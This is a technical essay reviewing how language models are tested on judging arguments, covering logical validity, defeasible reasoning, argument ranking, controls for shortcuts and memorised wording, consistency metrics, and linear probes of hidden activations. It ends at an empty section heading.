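### Inferences that are valid but sound wrong

Everyday judgments of some very short arguments differ from their deductive validity. In classical logic, any if-statement with a false first half is true, so from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, we can conclude that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Few people would accept this inference. On the other hand, "You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake" sounds fine but is invalid in the standard logic of permission, because the premise could be true when only fruit is allowed.

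Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, wrote 200 items of this kind from ten patterns of inference. Two patterns are valid but sound wrong, four are invalid but sound right, and the two standards agree on the other four. Seven models judged whether each conclusion followed, answering yes, no or undetermined. Four were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and three were ordinary chat models prompted to reason step by step.

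All four reasoning models scored 100% on the patterns where the standards agree. The table gives the percentage of everyday answers on the patterns where the standards conflict, so a low number means the model mostly followed formal logic.

| Model | Type | Valid but sounds wrong | Invalid but sounds right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | reasoning | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | reasoning | 2.5% | 12.1% |
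| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | reasoning | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | reasoning | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | chat | 25.0% | 92.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | chat | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | chat | 66.7% | 55.4% |

The two OLMo models started from the same base model, as did the two Qwen3 models, so the difference within each pair probably comes from later training. Llama's 92.9% is less impressive than it looks because Llama also answered yes to three quarters of the valid inferences that sound wrong, so it may be biased towards yes. Such a bias can make a model give the wrong answer even when it has evaluated the inference correctly.

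These results show that the reasoning models took "follows" in the logician's sense, which is a reasonable way to read the question, but not that they evaluate arguments by deductive logic. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, six of the seven models, including two of the chat models, gave the formal answer on more than 90% of the disputed items. When it asked what people would naturally infer, the two gpt-oss models gave the everyday answer about half the time and the other two reasoning models about three quarters of the time. Most of the models can apply either standard to some extent, and the formal one more reliably. An experimenter who used only the word "follows" would have learned mainly which standard each model uses by default.

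The everyday labels came from the philosophy and linguistics literature and from annotators with expertise in logic. Ozeki and colleagues did not survey ordinary people, and they acknowledge that nobody has checked how closely the individual items match human judgments. The items also don't test the content effect, because they vary the form of the inference but not the plausibility of its conclusion.

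### People's ratings as a standard

Large numbers of people have rated the strength of arguments, but there are no comparable ratings for validity. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four political experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information to reach a conclusion one wants. In two of these experiments, participants had rated arguments for and against a policy from 1 to 7. The study compared people's and models' average preference for the supporting argument over the opposing one in each version of the experiment.

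In one experiment, on oil drilling and an immigration bill, six of the seven models that gave enough answers agreed moderately with people (Kendall's τ between 0.38 and 0.52). In the other, on tax cuts and an education bill, no model's agreement was statistically significant, and the highest τ was 0.18. Pate and colleagues conclude that the models can't assess argument strength the way people do.

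That is not necessarily a fault in the models. In the original experiment on oil drilling, people's ratings of the arguments shifted towards their own party's side when they heard that the parties were far apart on the issue. A model that rated the arguments without using the party cue would rightly give different ratings.

Comparing each model's ratings of arguments with its own opinions avoids this problem. Someone who finds the arguments for a policy stronger should tend to support it. Across the versions of the two experiments, people's support closely followed their ratings of the arguments, with τ of 0.79 and 0.90. For the models, τ ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. The models' ratings were therefore a weaker guide to their opinions than people's were, which suggests that different processes may produce a model's ratings and its opinions.

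### Withdrawing a conclusion

An inference is defeasible if it is reasonable given what one knows but new information can undermine it. The driver's argument is an example. Two benchmarks test whether models adjust such conclusions correctly, and both use invented words so that a model can't answer from memory.

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) uses about 95,000 generated questions about whether a kind of animal inherits a property. In one set, the premises are that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox is a cat, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model is then given one more fact and has to classify the conclusion as now more likely, less likely or unaffected. "Cheetahs are cats and do not sleep in trees" should make it less likely, while "dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees" should make no difference.

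The best of twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, reached an F1 score of about 0.64. F1 combines the share of cases of a given kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one, and a perfect score is 1. Llama 3 correctly classified nearly all the strengthening facts about other kinds of cat and at least 94% of the weakening ones, but at most 2% of the irrelevant ones, so it treated almost every new fact as relevant. GPT-4o correctly classified at least 94% of the irrelevant facts and nearly all the weakening ones, but only about 1% of the simplest strengthening ones. Most models were also more likely to answer "less likely" when the new fact contained the word "not", a kind of shortcut that the memorised-patterns hypothesis predicts.

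Some of the labels are debatable. "Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees" is labelled as strengthening evidence, on the theory that varied examples strengthen a generalisation. When Allaway and McKeown had people answer 390 of the questions, the annotators agreed with one another on only half of the questions of this type, though agreement with the labels was 79% overall. GPT-4o's answer of "no impact" for the koala example may be as good as the official one.

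*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests the same ability over several steps, using 900 generated conversations in which a model receives one fact per turn about things with names like Kitylu and Atool. After each fact, the model judges whether a conclusion holds (yes, no or unknown). In the conversations about general rules and their exceptions, it also judges whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. A program works out the correct answers from the rules.

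Most models accepted facts that supported a conclusion they had just endorsed but resisted facts that defeated it. GPT-5.1 withdrew its conclusion in only 3.5% of cases where a new fact defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion but withdrew it in only 20% of cases. If both answers came from a single internal evaluation, we would expect them to match more often.

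On a gradual or Bayesian account, the answers "weakened" and "yes" can be consistent, because a conclusion can become weaker and still be likely enough to accept. But they are consistent only if some reason for the conclusion remains. In a chain of rules about invented things, an exception to one link usually removes the only reason.

The defence also can't explain the effect of question order, because no account of argument strength makes an argument's standing depend on which of two questions comes first. When Sadhu and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B about the effect of the new fact before asking whether the conclusion held, the share of defeating facts it labelled as weakening fell from 97% to 26%.

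Without longer reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones. Longer reasoning cut that gap to about 1 point. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was 67 points. It had almost no gap on a second set of conversations, about properties inherited through a hierarchy of categories. So the failure depends on the kind of problem, and neither set's result measures a general ability to withdraw conclusions.

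For the bias analysis, Sadhu and colleagues sorted the updates into five conditions. In two of them, the conclusion is already defeated and the new fact doesn't change that. No condition includes a new fact that restores a defeated conclusion, so the analysis measures defeat but not reinstatement.

### Ranking the arguments in a whole debate

To test judgments about many arguments at once, Sanayei and colleagues used two collections of debates in which annotators had marked which arguments attack or support each other. One divides the play *Twelve Angry Men* into three debates, one for each act, and the other contains short debates from DebatePedia, an online encyclopedia of arguments for and against. Together they have 325 arguments and 303 relations. The researchers gave the models a numbered list of the arguments without the relations and asked them to rank the arguments based on logical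 strength and on the attacks and supports between them. They then compared the models' rankings with the QuAD ranking.

On the DebatePedia debates, the average Spearman correlation was 0.11 with this plain prompt. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples and had the model discuss each argument, list the relations, and then rank the arguments. On the play, it rose from 0.11 to 0.35. The four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024, so the absolute scores probably understate what current models can do.

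Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning the standard it was scored against. QuAD with equal starting weights doesn't take into account how good an argument is in itself. For example, one argument in a DebatePedia debate on random breath tests for drivers is a US Centers for Disease Control report that alcohol-related crashes were 20% lower in states with sobriety checkpoints. QuAD ranks this argument joint last because another argument attacks it. Under the plain prompt, a model that ranked it highly because of its source would score lower, even though the prompt asked about logical strength. The worked examples show the model that an argument's source doesn't affect its ranking.

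Other results are harder to excuse. Correlations were higher for the play's last act, which has 11 arguments (0.43 with the best prompt), than for the first two, which have 39 and 33 (0.33 and 0.28). With the plain prompt, the models ranked short arguments more accurately than most longer ones, though the worked examples largely removed this bias. Changing the order of the arguments while keeping every attack and support lowered Llama 3 70B's correlation from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. QuAD assigns the same strengths whatever order the arguments come in, so reordering them would not have affected a model that computed QuAD, or anything like it, from the relations.

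A model could fail at this task because it misses the relations between arguments or because it misuses them. Sanayei and colleagues also scored the lists of relations that the models wrote before ranking. On the last act of the play, with the best prompt, GPT-4o listed nearly all the attacks and supports (an F1 score of 0.90), but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.41 with QuAD's.

### Giving the model the graph

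One can isolate the second step by telling the model which argument attacks which and asking it to apply the rule. Li and colleagues did this with 2,000 randomly generated graphs of 6 to 25 arguments, and explained the labelling procedure in the prompt. The share of cases in which the models found the exact grounded extension ranged from 15% for GPT-3.5 to 54% for GPT-4o. The models added attacks that weren't in the graph, dropped labels they had already assigned, or stopped before finishing the procedure.

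Training fixed most of this. After 60,000 examples, two small models got 95% and 97% right. On graphs larger than any they had trained on, they averaged 80% and 85%, while versions trained on the answers without the steps averaged 58% and 68%. Learning the steps evidently gave the models something closer to a general procedure.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Çalık and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test of this kind, and it is harder. Its 1,440 problems require the model to build arguments from premises and rules, work out which ones defeat which, and sometimes add a premise or rule that changes the outcome. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4% of the problems completely. The next best solved 62.9%. The test did not include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

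When asked for the status of several claims under grounded semantics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned 90% of the available partial credit but got every claim right in only 34% of problems. Wrong answers were more common for claims that depended on long derivations and for claims that grounded semantics leaves undecided.

Almost all of these problems are in symbols, so a high score doesn't show that a model would recognise an objection in conversation. Deveci and colleagues tested the connection by training Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on freshly generated problems. The share of new problems it solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, but its accuracy on DEFREASING barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.2%. On Belief-R, another test in ordinary language, it almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, before or after training. Three other tests of defeasible reasoning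 in ordinary language improved by one or two points. So a model that can compute grounded semantics on request doesn't necessarily use the same rules to judge ordinary arguments.

### Agreeing with QuAD by counting objections

Even if a model's rankings agreed closely with QuAD's, the model might not be computing anything like QuAD, as the debate on random breath tests shows. That debate has eight arguments. The main claim, that the tests deter drunk driving, has three supporters and one attacker. The attacker has one supporter, and two of the claim's supporters have one attacker each. With equal starting weights of 0.5, QuAD gives the supported attacker 0.75, the main claim 0.49, and the two attacked supporters 0.25. The other four arguments stay at 0.5 because nothing attacks or supports them.

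A judge who ignored support and only counted objections would find five arguments with none and three with one each. If tied arguments share their average rank, this judge's ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with QuAD's. If the judge must rank the arguments in strict order and breaks ties at random, the average correlation falls to 0.77. No strict ordering could score above 0.93, because QuAD has ties, with four arguments at 0.5 and two at 0.25. Sanayei and colleagues report no baseline of this kind, so it is unclear how much of the models' 0.46 average reflects more than a rough sense of which arguments face objections.

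This debate also can't test reinstatement, because no argument in it attacks an attacker. Of the 21 pairs that QuAD ranks, counting objections puts 15 in the same order and ties the other six, all of which depend on support.

A better test uses arguments that counting and the formal rules rank differently. In the bridge exchange, the passenger could raise one objection that the driver never answers, or two or three independent objections, each of which the driver answers. The passenger could also raise one objection and then defeat the driver's reply to it, for example by saying that the report of a fault in another city was from yesterday. The table gives the standing of the driver's original argument in each case, again with starting weights of 0.5.

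| Objections to the driver's argument | All objections | Objections without a reply | Grounded status | QuAD strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, unanswered | 1 | 1 | out | 0.25 |
| Two, both answered | 2 | 0 | in | 0.28 |
| Three, all answered | 3 | 0 | in | 0.21 |
| One, answered, but the reply is defeated | 1 | 0 | out | 0.31 |

A judge who counts all objections prefers the first and last cases, and one who counts only unanswered objections rates the last three equally. Grounded semantics accepts the argument only in the second and third cases. QuAD ranks the last case first and the third case last. Each method orders the four cases differently, so a model's ranking of them can distinguish between the methods, which its ranking of the breath-test debate can't do.

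The values in the QuAD column are close together and depend on the starting weights. If the driver's replies have a weight of 0.9, for example, the second and third cases rise to 0.45 and 0.43, well above the first, and the fourth lies in between at 0.36. This brings QuAD much closer to the grounded verdict. The experimenter therefore needs to ask the model beforehand, again in separate conversations, how strong it considers each objection and reply. Using the same objections and replies in all four cases, and repeating the set on several topics, makes it less likely that one unusually convincing remark decides the ranking.

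## Ruling out memorised wording and conversational habits

The four versions of the bridge exchange separate one formal rule from another, but a model could still pass this test by relying on conversational habits. A driver with a good answer tends to say something like "that fault was in another city", while a driver without one tends to change the subject. A model might tell these replies apart by their phrasing, without working out how either affects the objection. To rule this out, an experimenter needs pairs of texts that make the same argument in different words, and pairs that share most of their wording but make different arguments.

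### The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

Someone who argues that you should take an umbrella because it is raining relies on the unstated premise that getting wet is bad. Researchers call such a premise a warrant. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) tests models on warrants with 1,970 items. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and the model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The other warrant is a foil, written to resemble the correct one closely but make the same reason support the opposite claim.

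In one item, the claim is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect alternative is that they all do.

The test seemed difficult in the competition described in *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), where the best of 21 systems scored 71% and many barely beat guessing. Niven and Kao (2019) then trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on the task 20 times, as reported in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. The best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task.

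Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about search engines and monopolies to do this, so they looked for wording that gave away the right answer. One simple rule is to pick the warrant that contains "not" when the other lacks it. This rule applies to 64% of the items and is right on 61% of those. With guesses on the rest, it scores 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing on every item. Words such as "is", "do" and "cannot" gave similar hints, and a trained model can combine them. When BERT saw only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, it had no argument to evaluate, but its best run still scored 71%.

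Their decisive test used a mirrored dataset, which added a copy of each item with the claim negated so that the wrong warrant became the right one. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. A method that looks only at the warrants picks the same one in both versions, so it is right in exactly one of them. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the mirrored set, and its best run reached 53%.

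Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. The mirrored set supports this much better than their other calculation, which adds up small gains between the best runs of different setups. But mirroring didn't remove every cue, because models trained on mirrored items scored above chance again. Niven and Kao attribute this to combinations of words in the claim and the warrant.

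*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 tasks, tested much newer models on the original items. On its five reasoning tasks, which include choosing the warrant, GPT-4.1 had an average F1 score of 0.56, which fell to 0.47 when it was prompted to think step by step. Even a high score on unmirrored items wouldn't show that a model had stopped using cues. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) uses a different safeguard in its test of 112,212 questions. The model has to fill in a missing part of an argument, and all the wrong options come from the same argument, so topic and vocabulary alone don't reveal the answer.

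### Shortcuts and their controls

The word "not" is one of several features that can stand in for evaluation. The table lists the main ones, each with a change to the text that would expose it.

| Shortcut | Change to the text | Correct verdict on the original argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cue words | The driver introduces the remark about the app's new logo with "That's beside the point, because" | still rejected |
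| Usual opinion on the topic | The exchange concerns invented objects, or the app reports the bridge open and the driver argues that it is | unchanged |
| Longer arguments | The passenger pads the objection with details that add nothing | unchanged |
| Later arguments | The driver mentions the other city before the passenger objects | unchanged |
| Last speaker | The driver replies with the remark about the logo instead of the other city | accepted becomes rejected |
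| Agreement with the user | The user takes the driver's part in one version and the passenger's in another | unchanged |
| Known textbook example | New names and objects replace the familiar ones | unchanged |
| Known textbook example | The familiar wording stays, but a crucial premise changes | reversed |

Order and length affect debate rankings, but cue words can have a larger effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave models the correct answers to factual questions and had them mark GPT-4's answers as right or wrong. Llama-3-8B, a small model, correctly judged 91% of right answers when they were worded neutrally, but 54% when they contained hedges. On wrong answers, hedges raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%. The model apparently treated hedging as a sign of error, so a test with only wrong answers would have made hedges seem to improve its judgment.

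A reworded task has to match the original in difficulty as well as meaning. *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* (2023) varied how models had to report the arguments they found in a text, for instance asking them to label words instead of giving line numbers. The results changed so much that the paper concluded the models, which included GPT-4, weren't reasoning. That conclusion may be too strong, since a person who can spot an argument might also make mistakes when labelling every word of it.

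### Famous puzzles in new words

A model may get a textbook example right because it has read the answer. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, tested this with "Einstein" and "Zebra", two logic puzzles that are widely available online. The solver uses clues, such as that the dog owner drinks coffee, to fill in a five-by-five grid. Beyer and Reed translated the clues into symbols and then replaced the symbols with new words. In some versions they replaced whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies, and in others only the items within each category, such as yellow with azure. Someone who solves the puzzle by deduction should find every version about equally hard.

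GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly, but when all five categories were new, their accuracy was close to the 20% expected from random placement. Swapping items within the categories lowered accuracy about as much, even though a colour like azure is not much stranger than yellow. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, did well with up to two new categories and then declined.

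Recall of the text doesn't fully explain the models' scores, since most did better on a plainly rephrased version of the Zebra puzzle than on the wording found online. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can solve.

The reverse control keeps the familiar words and changes the logic. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) altered well-known puzzles in this way and found that models often failed to reason through the new versions. The same control works for arguments. In the textbook example of defeat, we conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. If we learn instead that Tweety is a sparrow, the conclusion should stand, and a model that withdraws it is probably repeating the textbook example from memory.

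A model that has memorised examples may also have learned a general method. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The models memorised many of the training puzzles, but their reasoning also improved as they memorised more.

### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

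Writing equivalent versions by hand is slow. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a program write them for a very simple task. The program lines up between 4 and 1,024 people in a random order and describes the line in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", one for each pair of neighbours. The model must then answer whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other.

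To make an equivalent version, the program reverses some sentences ("Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the sentences and the list of names. It can also use other relations, some with invented words, add sentences about unrelated people, or write "Bob is not in front of Amy", which means the same as "Bob is behind Amy" when everyone stands in one line.

Each question now has two versions. Let R be the share of pairs in which the model gets both right, D the share in which it gets both wrong, and U the share in which it gets exactly one right. Then

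R + D + U = 1, mean accuracy = R + U/2, and invariance = R + D.

Invariance is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both versions of a question. GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right in 32.9% of pairs, but its overall accuracy was similar on the original questions (70.0%) and the equivalents (72.0%) because the changes for better and worse nearly cancelled out. Rewording explains only part of this inconsistency, since GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to an identical prompt just 75% of the time, compared with 67% across the two versions. Any test of rewording therefore needs to measure how often the model's answer changes when the prompt is simply repeated.

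It would be natural to conclude that a more consistent model is a better one. Jiang and Zhai did an experiment on Qwen3-8B that shows why this is wrong. They disabled four of its attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Invariance rose from 81% to 93%, while accuracy fell on both versions. Their figures and the formulas above determine R, D and U:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
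| Accuracy on original questions | 64.5% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy on equivalent questions | 59.5% | 52.0% |
| Invariance | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| Both right (R) | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Both wrong (D) | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| Exactly one right (U) | 19.0% | 7.0% |

All of the gain in consistency came from pairs that the model now got wrong both times. Qwen3-8B already answered yes to more than 80% of the questions, although the right answer was yes for only half. Its verdict depends on its answer margin, the difference between its scores for YES and NO. Disabling the four heads removed about 40% of the part of the margin that reflected the right answer, while disabling random heads removed at most 3%. The preference for yes then decided more of the answers. A model that always said yes would be 100% consistent and 50% accurate.

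This is why the table of shortcuts needs changes that reverse the verdict as well as changes that preserve it. For the bridge exchange, an experimenter could write the driver's good reply and the remark about the logo in two wordings each, and give credit only if the model judges all four correctly. A model that always accepts the driver's argument or always sides with the last speaker then scores zero, and one that guesses at random gets credit one time in sixteen.

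Equivalent versions can also reveal an unintended cue. Jiang and Zhai saw a problem in the scores before they knew its cause, which was that an early version of their program listed the names in the same order as the line. After training on such questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99% at every length. Once the program shuffled the names, the model scored 62% on the original questions and 66% on the equivalents, about five points above the untrained model. The larger Qwen3.5-27B used the cue without any training on the task, scoring 90.5% with the ordered list and 77.3% without it.

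The paper acknowledges that the task still has a loophole. Because the question is always about the two ends of the line, a single sentence that puts Amy in front of anybody shows that she is at the front. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort answered more than 99% of both versions correctly on lines of up to 1,024 people, but it may not have had to follow the chain.

Qwen3.5-27B handled invented comparatives about as well as real ones, but with invented words for directions, no model's consistency was better than chance, even though the prompt explained how the words were related. A failure on nonsense words might mean that a model depends on familiar associations, or only that it loses track of which new words are opposites.

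### Persuading people and judging arguments

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2026) compares how well models debate with how well they understand arguments. Debating well might seem to be good evidence of understanding, since a debater has to answer what the other side says. The study collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In most of them, the model's instructions were based on formal rules for educational debate. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that some of the debaters were AI systems, scored the arguments on criteria such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the debater had dealt with counterarguments.

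Of the people who debated a model with the formal rules, 11% reported changing their minds, compared with 3% of those who debated ordinary ChatGPT. Fifteen other people listened to audio versions of the debates. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved reported a change of mind 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew.

Four models then scored the same transcripts. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.86. Agreement between models and annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the criterion, and no model averaged more than 0.3. De Wynter and Yuan call the models' agreement near chance, which is fair for Phi-3.5 on several criteria but less so for GPT-4o, which reached 0.6 on whether the reasons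 were consistent and relevant.

The models' verdicts were also less consistent with their own scores. The annotators chose the debater to whom they had given the higher total score in 73% of debates, compared with an average of 55% for the models. The models named the second player as the winner 62% of the time, while the annotators did so 37% of the time. The models may habitually favour the second position, but in the debates with people the second player was the AI, so they could equally be favouring fluent prose. Swapping the players' positions would distinguish these explanations. The annotators' agreement on the winner was only 0.41, so their choice of winner is a weak standard.

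De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can persuade without understanding the dialogue. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they used different models as debaters and judges to keep the judges from favouring their own text. GPT-4 Turbo did most of the debating, and it might have judged better than the four models that did the scoring. The study does show that persuading an audience is poor evidence that a model can evaluate arguments, since the same arguments persuaded far fewer of the listeners who knew an AI was involved.

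A better test of debating skill is whether an objection defeats its target. In one ArgGYM task, Deveci and colleagues ask the model to overrule a justified claim and justify the opposing one. A program checks whether the model has succeeded, so eloquence doesn't help.

### Is a broad enough pattern a theory?

A critic may object that all these controls rest on a false contrast between patterns and theories. "Pick the warrant that contains 'not'" is a narrow pattern. "Accept a reply that mentions the same thing as the objection" is broader, and "Accept a reply that gives a reason to doubt the objection" is broader still and close to what a logician means by defeat. If patterns gradually become theories as they get broader, then a model with broad enough patterns has a theory, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two it has.

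The critic is right that there is no sharp boundary, but we can still measure how broad a pattern is. The experimenter finds out how far the model's judgments transfer to new wording, new topics and new shapes of argument. One simple measure compares scores above chance:

transfer = (accuracy on new items − chance) / (accuracy on familiar items − chance).

The share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps on the new items is 1 if its accuracy doesn't drop and 0 if it falls to chance. For BERT's median scores on the original and mirrored warrant items, this share is (0.505 − 0.5) / (0.712 − 0.5), or about 0.02.

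**Wording.** Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B in two ways and tested both versions on "in front of" and "behind", which they had left out of the training. Ordinary training on correct answers brought the model to 100% on the relations it had practised, but it scored 56% on the new one, the same as before training. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own correct answers, raised the score on the new relation to 81%. The two methods used different data and budgets, so this doesn't prove that one is better in general, but it does show that the same model can learn a narrow pattern or a broader one, and that a test can tell them apart. Even the model trained with reinforcement learning failed on long lines. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, likewise found that trained models remained brittle on problems that take at most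 three steps.

In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained BERT and three similar models to recognise sentences that contain an argument. The models did well on the dataset they were trained on but markedly worse on others among the study's 17 datasets. Sentences with and without arguments had almost the same structure but different subject matter, so the models could learn which topics people argue about instead of what an argument is. Training on several datasets together helped, as one would expect if more varied data teaches the models a broader pattern.

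A high score on a new task doesn't necessarily show transfer, since the model may already have had the skill. Ajjour and colleagues trained models on 45 of their tasks and tested them on the one left out. Mistral-22b scored 0.89 at spotting personal attacks when that task was left out, and 0.91 after training on it. But GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 without any of this training.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) used chains of up to 25 arguments in which each attacks the one before. The first argument stands only if the chain has an odd number of arguments. GPT-4o was right about chains of two, but it did poorly on even chains of four or more because it accepted the first argument and dismissed the attacks on it. It still did fairly well on odd chains of up to 25, so a test with only odd chains would have suggested that it understood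 reinstatement. The reasoning model o1-preview got all 75 of its test items right.

GPT-4o's case also shows a weakness in the measure, because accepting the first argument is a habit that carries over to chains of any length, just as always answering yes carries over to any question. A broad habit like this shouldn't count as evaluation, so the new items must include enough cases in which the right verdict changes. The critic's point is then no longer an objection, because the working-theory hypothesis predicts a pattern that gives the right verdicts across new wording, topics and shapes, and changes them when the argument changes. We can't tell from the model's answers alone whether one mechanism produces those verdicts or many that together cover the same cases.

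## Reading a validity verdict from hidden activations

A model's activations can contain information about an argument's validity that its answers don't reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, whether the conclusions of 1,200 logical arguments followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time and scored 50%, since half the arguments were valid. Its answers therefore gave no sign that it could tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but a linear probe trained on its activations separated the two kinds with few errors.

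A probe may separate valid from invalid arguments even when the model's answers do not. The model may represent validity without expressing it in its answers, or the probe may have found some other difference between the two sets of arguments. Most of the effort in a good probing experiment goes into telling these possibilities apart.

### Training the probe

The test uses 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written on 20 topics, for a total of 600 sets of premises. Each set appears twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a foil that changes the meaning of that conclusion in one place. In 527 of the 600 foils, the change turns a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse.

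The researchers run the model on every item and record the activation at one layer and one token position, such as the last token of the prompt or the token of the answer. In Qwen3-0.6B, this activation is a list of 1,024 numbers. After rescaling the numbers so that each has the same average and spread, the researchers fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability:

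P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the rescaled activation, w is a list of 1,024 weights, w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the probability is high for the valid training items and low for the foils.

A classifier with that many weights can usually fit 1,200 items perfectly even with random labels, so its accuracy on its own training items is uninformative. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem and may also produce more useful probes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had found a direction in the activations that changes the model's answer. It found that probes trained without a penalty favour features that don't affect the output as expected when researchers intervene on them.

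Holding out random items, the usual way to test a classifier, would be too lenient here. Suppose the true conclusion of one proof is a negative sentence on all 20 topics. Its foils are then mostly positive, and a probe that recognises the proof from its training topics could classify the conclusions on the remaining topics correctly by checking for "not". Villuri and colleagues therefore trained on 29 structures, tested on the 30th, and repeated this for each structure. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took a similar precaution in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where they probed models' step-by-step reasoning. They kept all activations from one question on the same side of the train-test split, because activations from a single chain of reasoning resemble one another.

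Trying every layer on the test items and reporting the best one can also inflate the result, because the test items have then been used to design the probe. Villuri and colleagues instead chose the layer by splitting the 29 training structures again, and tested only that layer on the 30th. They chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and the final score was within 0.001 of the score from choosing the layer on the test items. The precaution matters more when the signal is weak and many layers score about equally well.

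The score in question is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen valid item gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen invalid one:

AUC = (pairs with the valid item higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all valid–invalid pairs.

If three valid items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two foils score 0.6 and 0.1, the valid item scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. A model that gives everything the same score also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on where one draws the line between valid and invalid.

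The probe on Qwen3-0.6B had an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8% at a probability threshold of 0.5. Items from the same proof tend to be easy or hard together, so the 1,200 items are weaker evidence than 1,200 unrelated ones would be. To allow for this, Villuri and colleagues drew 30 proof structures at random with replacement 2,000 times and recomputed the AUC each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.950 to 0.976.

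Random labels show how well a probe could do by luck or by memorising. When Villuri and colleagues shuffled the labels within each structure, the chance of matching the real score was at most one in a thousand. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a stricter version, the control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, it can memorise individual words, so its success on the real task is less impressive.

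A probe that detects a real but irrelevant difference between the classes will pass both checks. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that identified from a model's activations whether a problem called for deduction, induction (generalising from cases) or abduction (inferring the best explanation). It was right 100% of the time, and the chance of doing that with shuffled labels was below 0.0002. But the three kinds of problem also had different formats, and the paper found that this explained the result entirely and that the model did not reason differently about the three kinds.

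### How much of the signal concerns validity?

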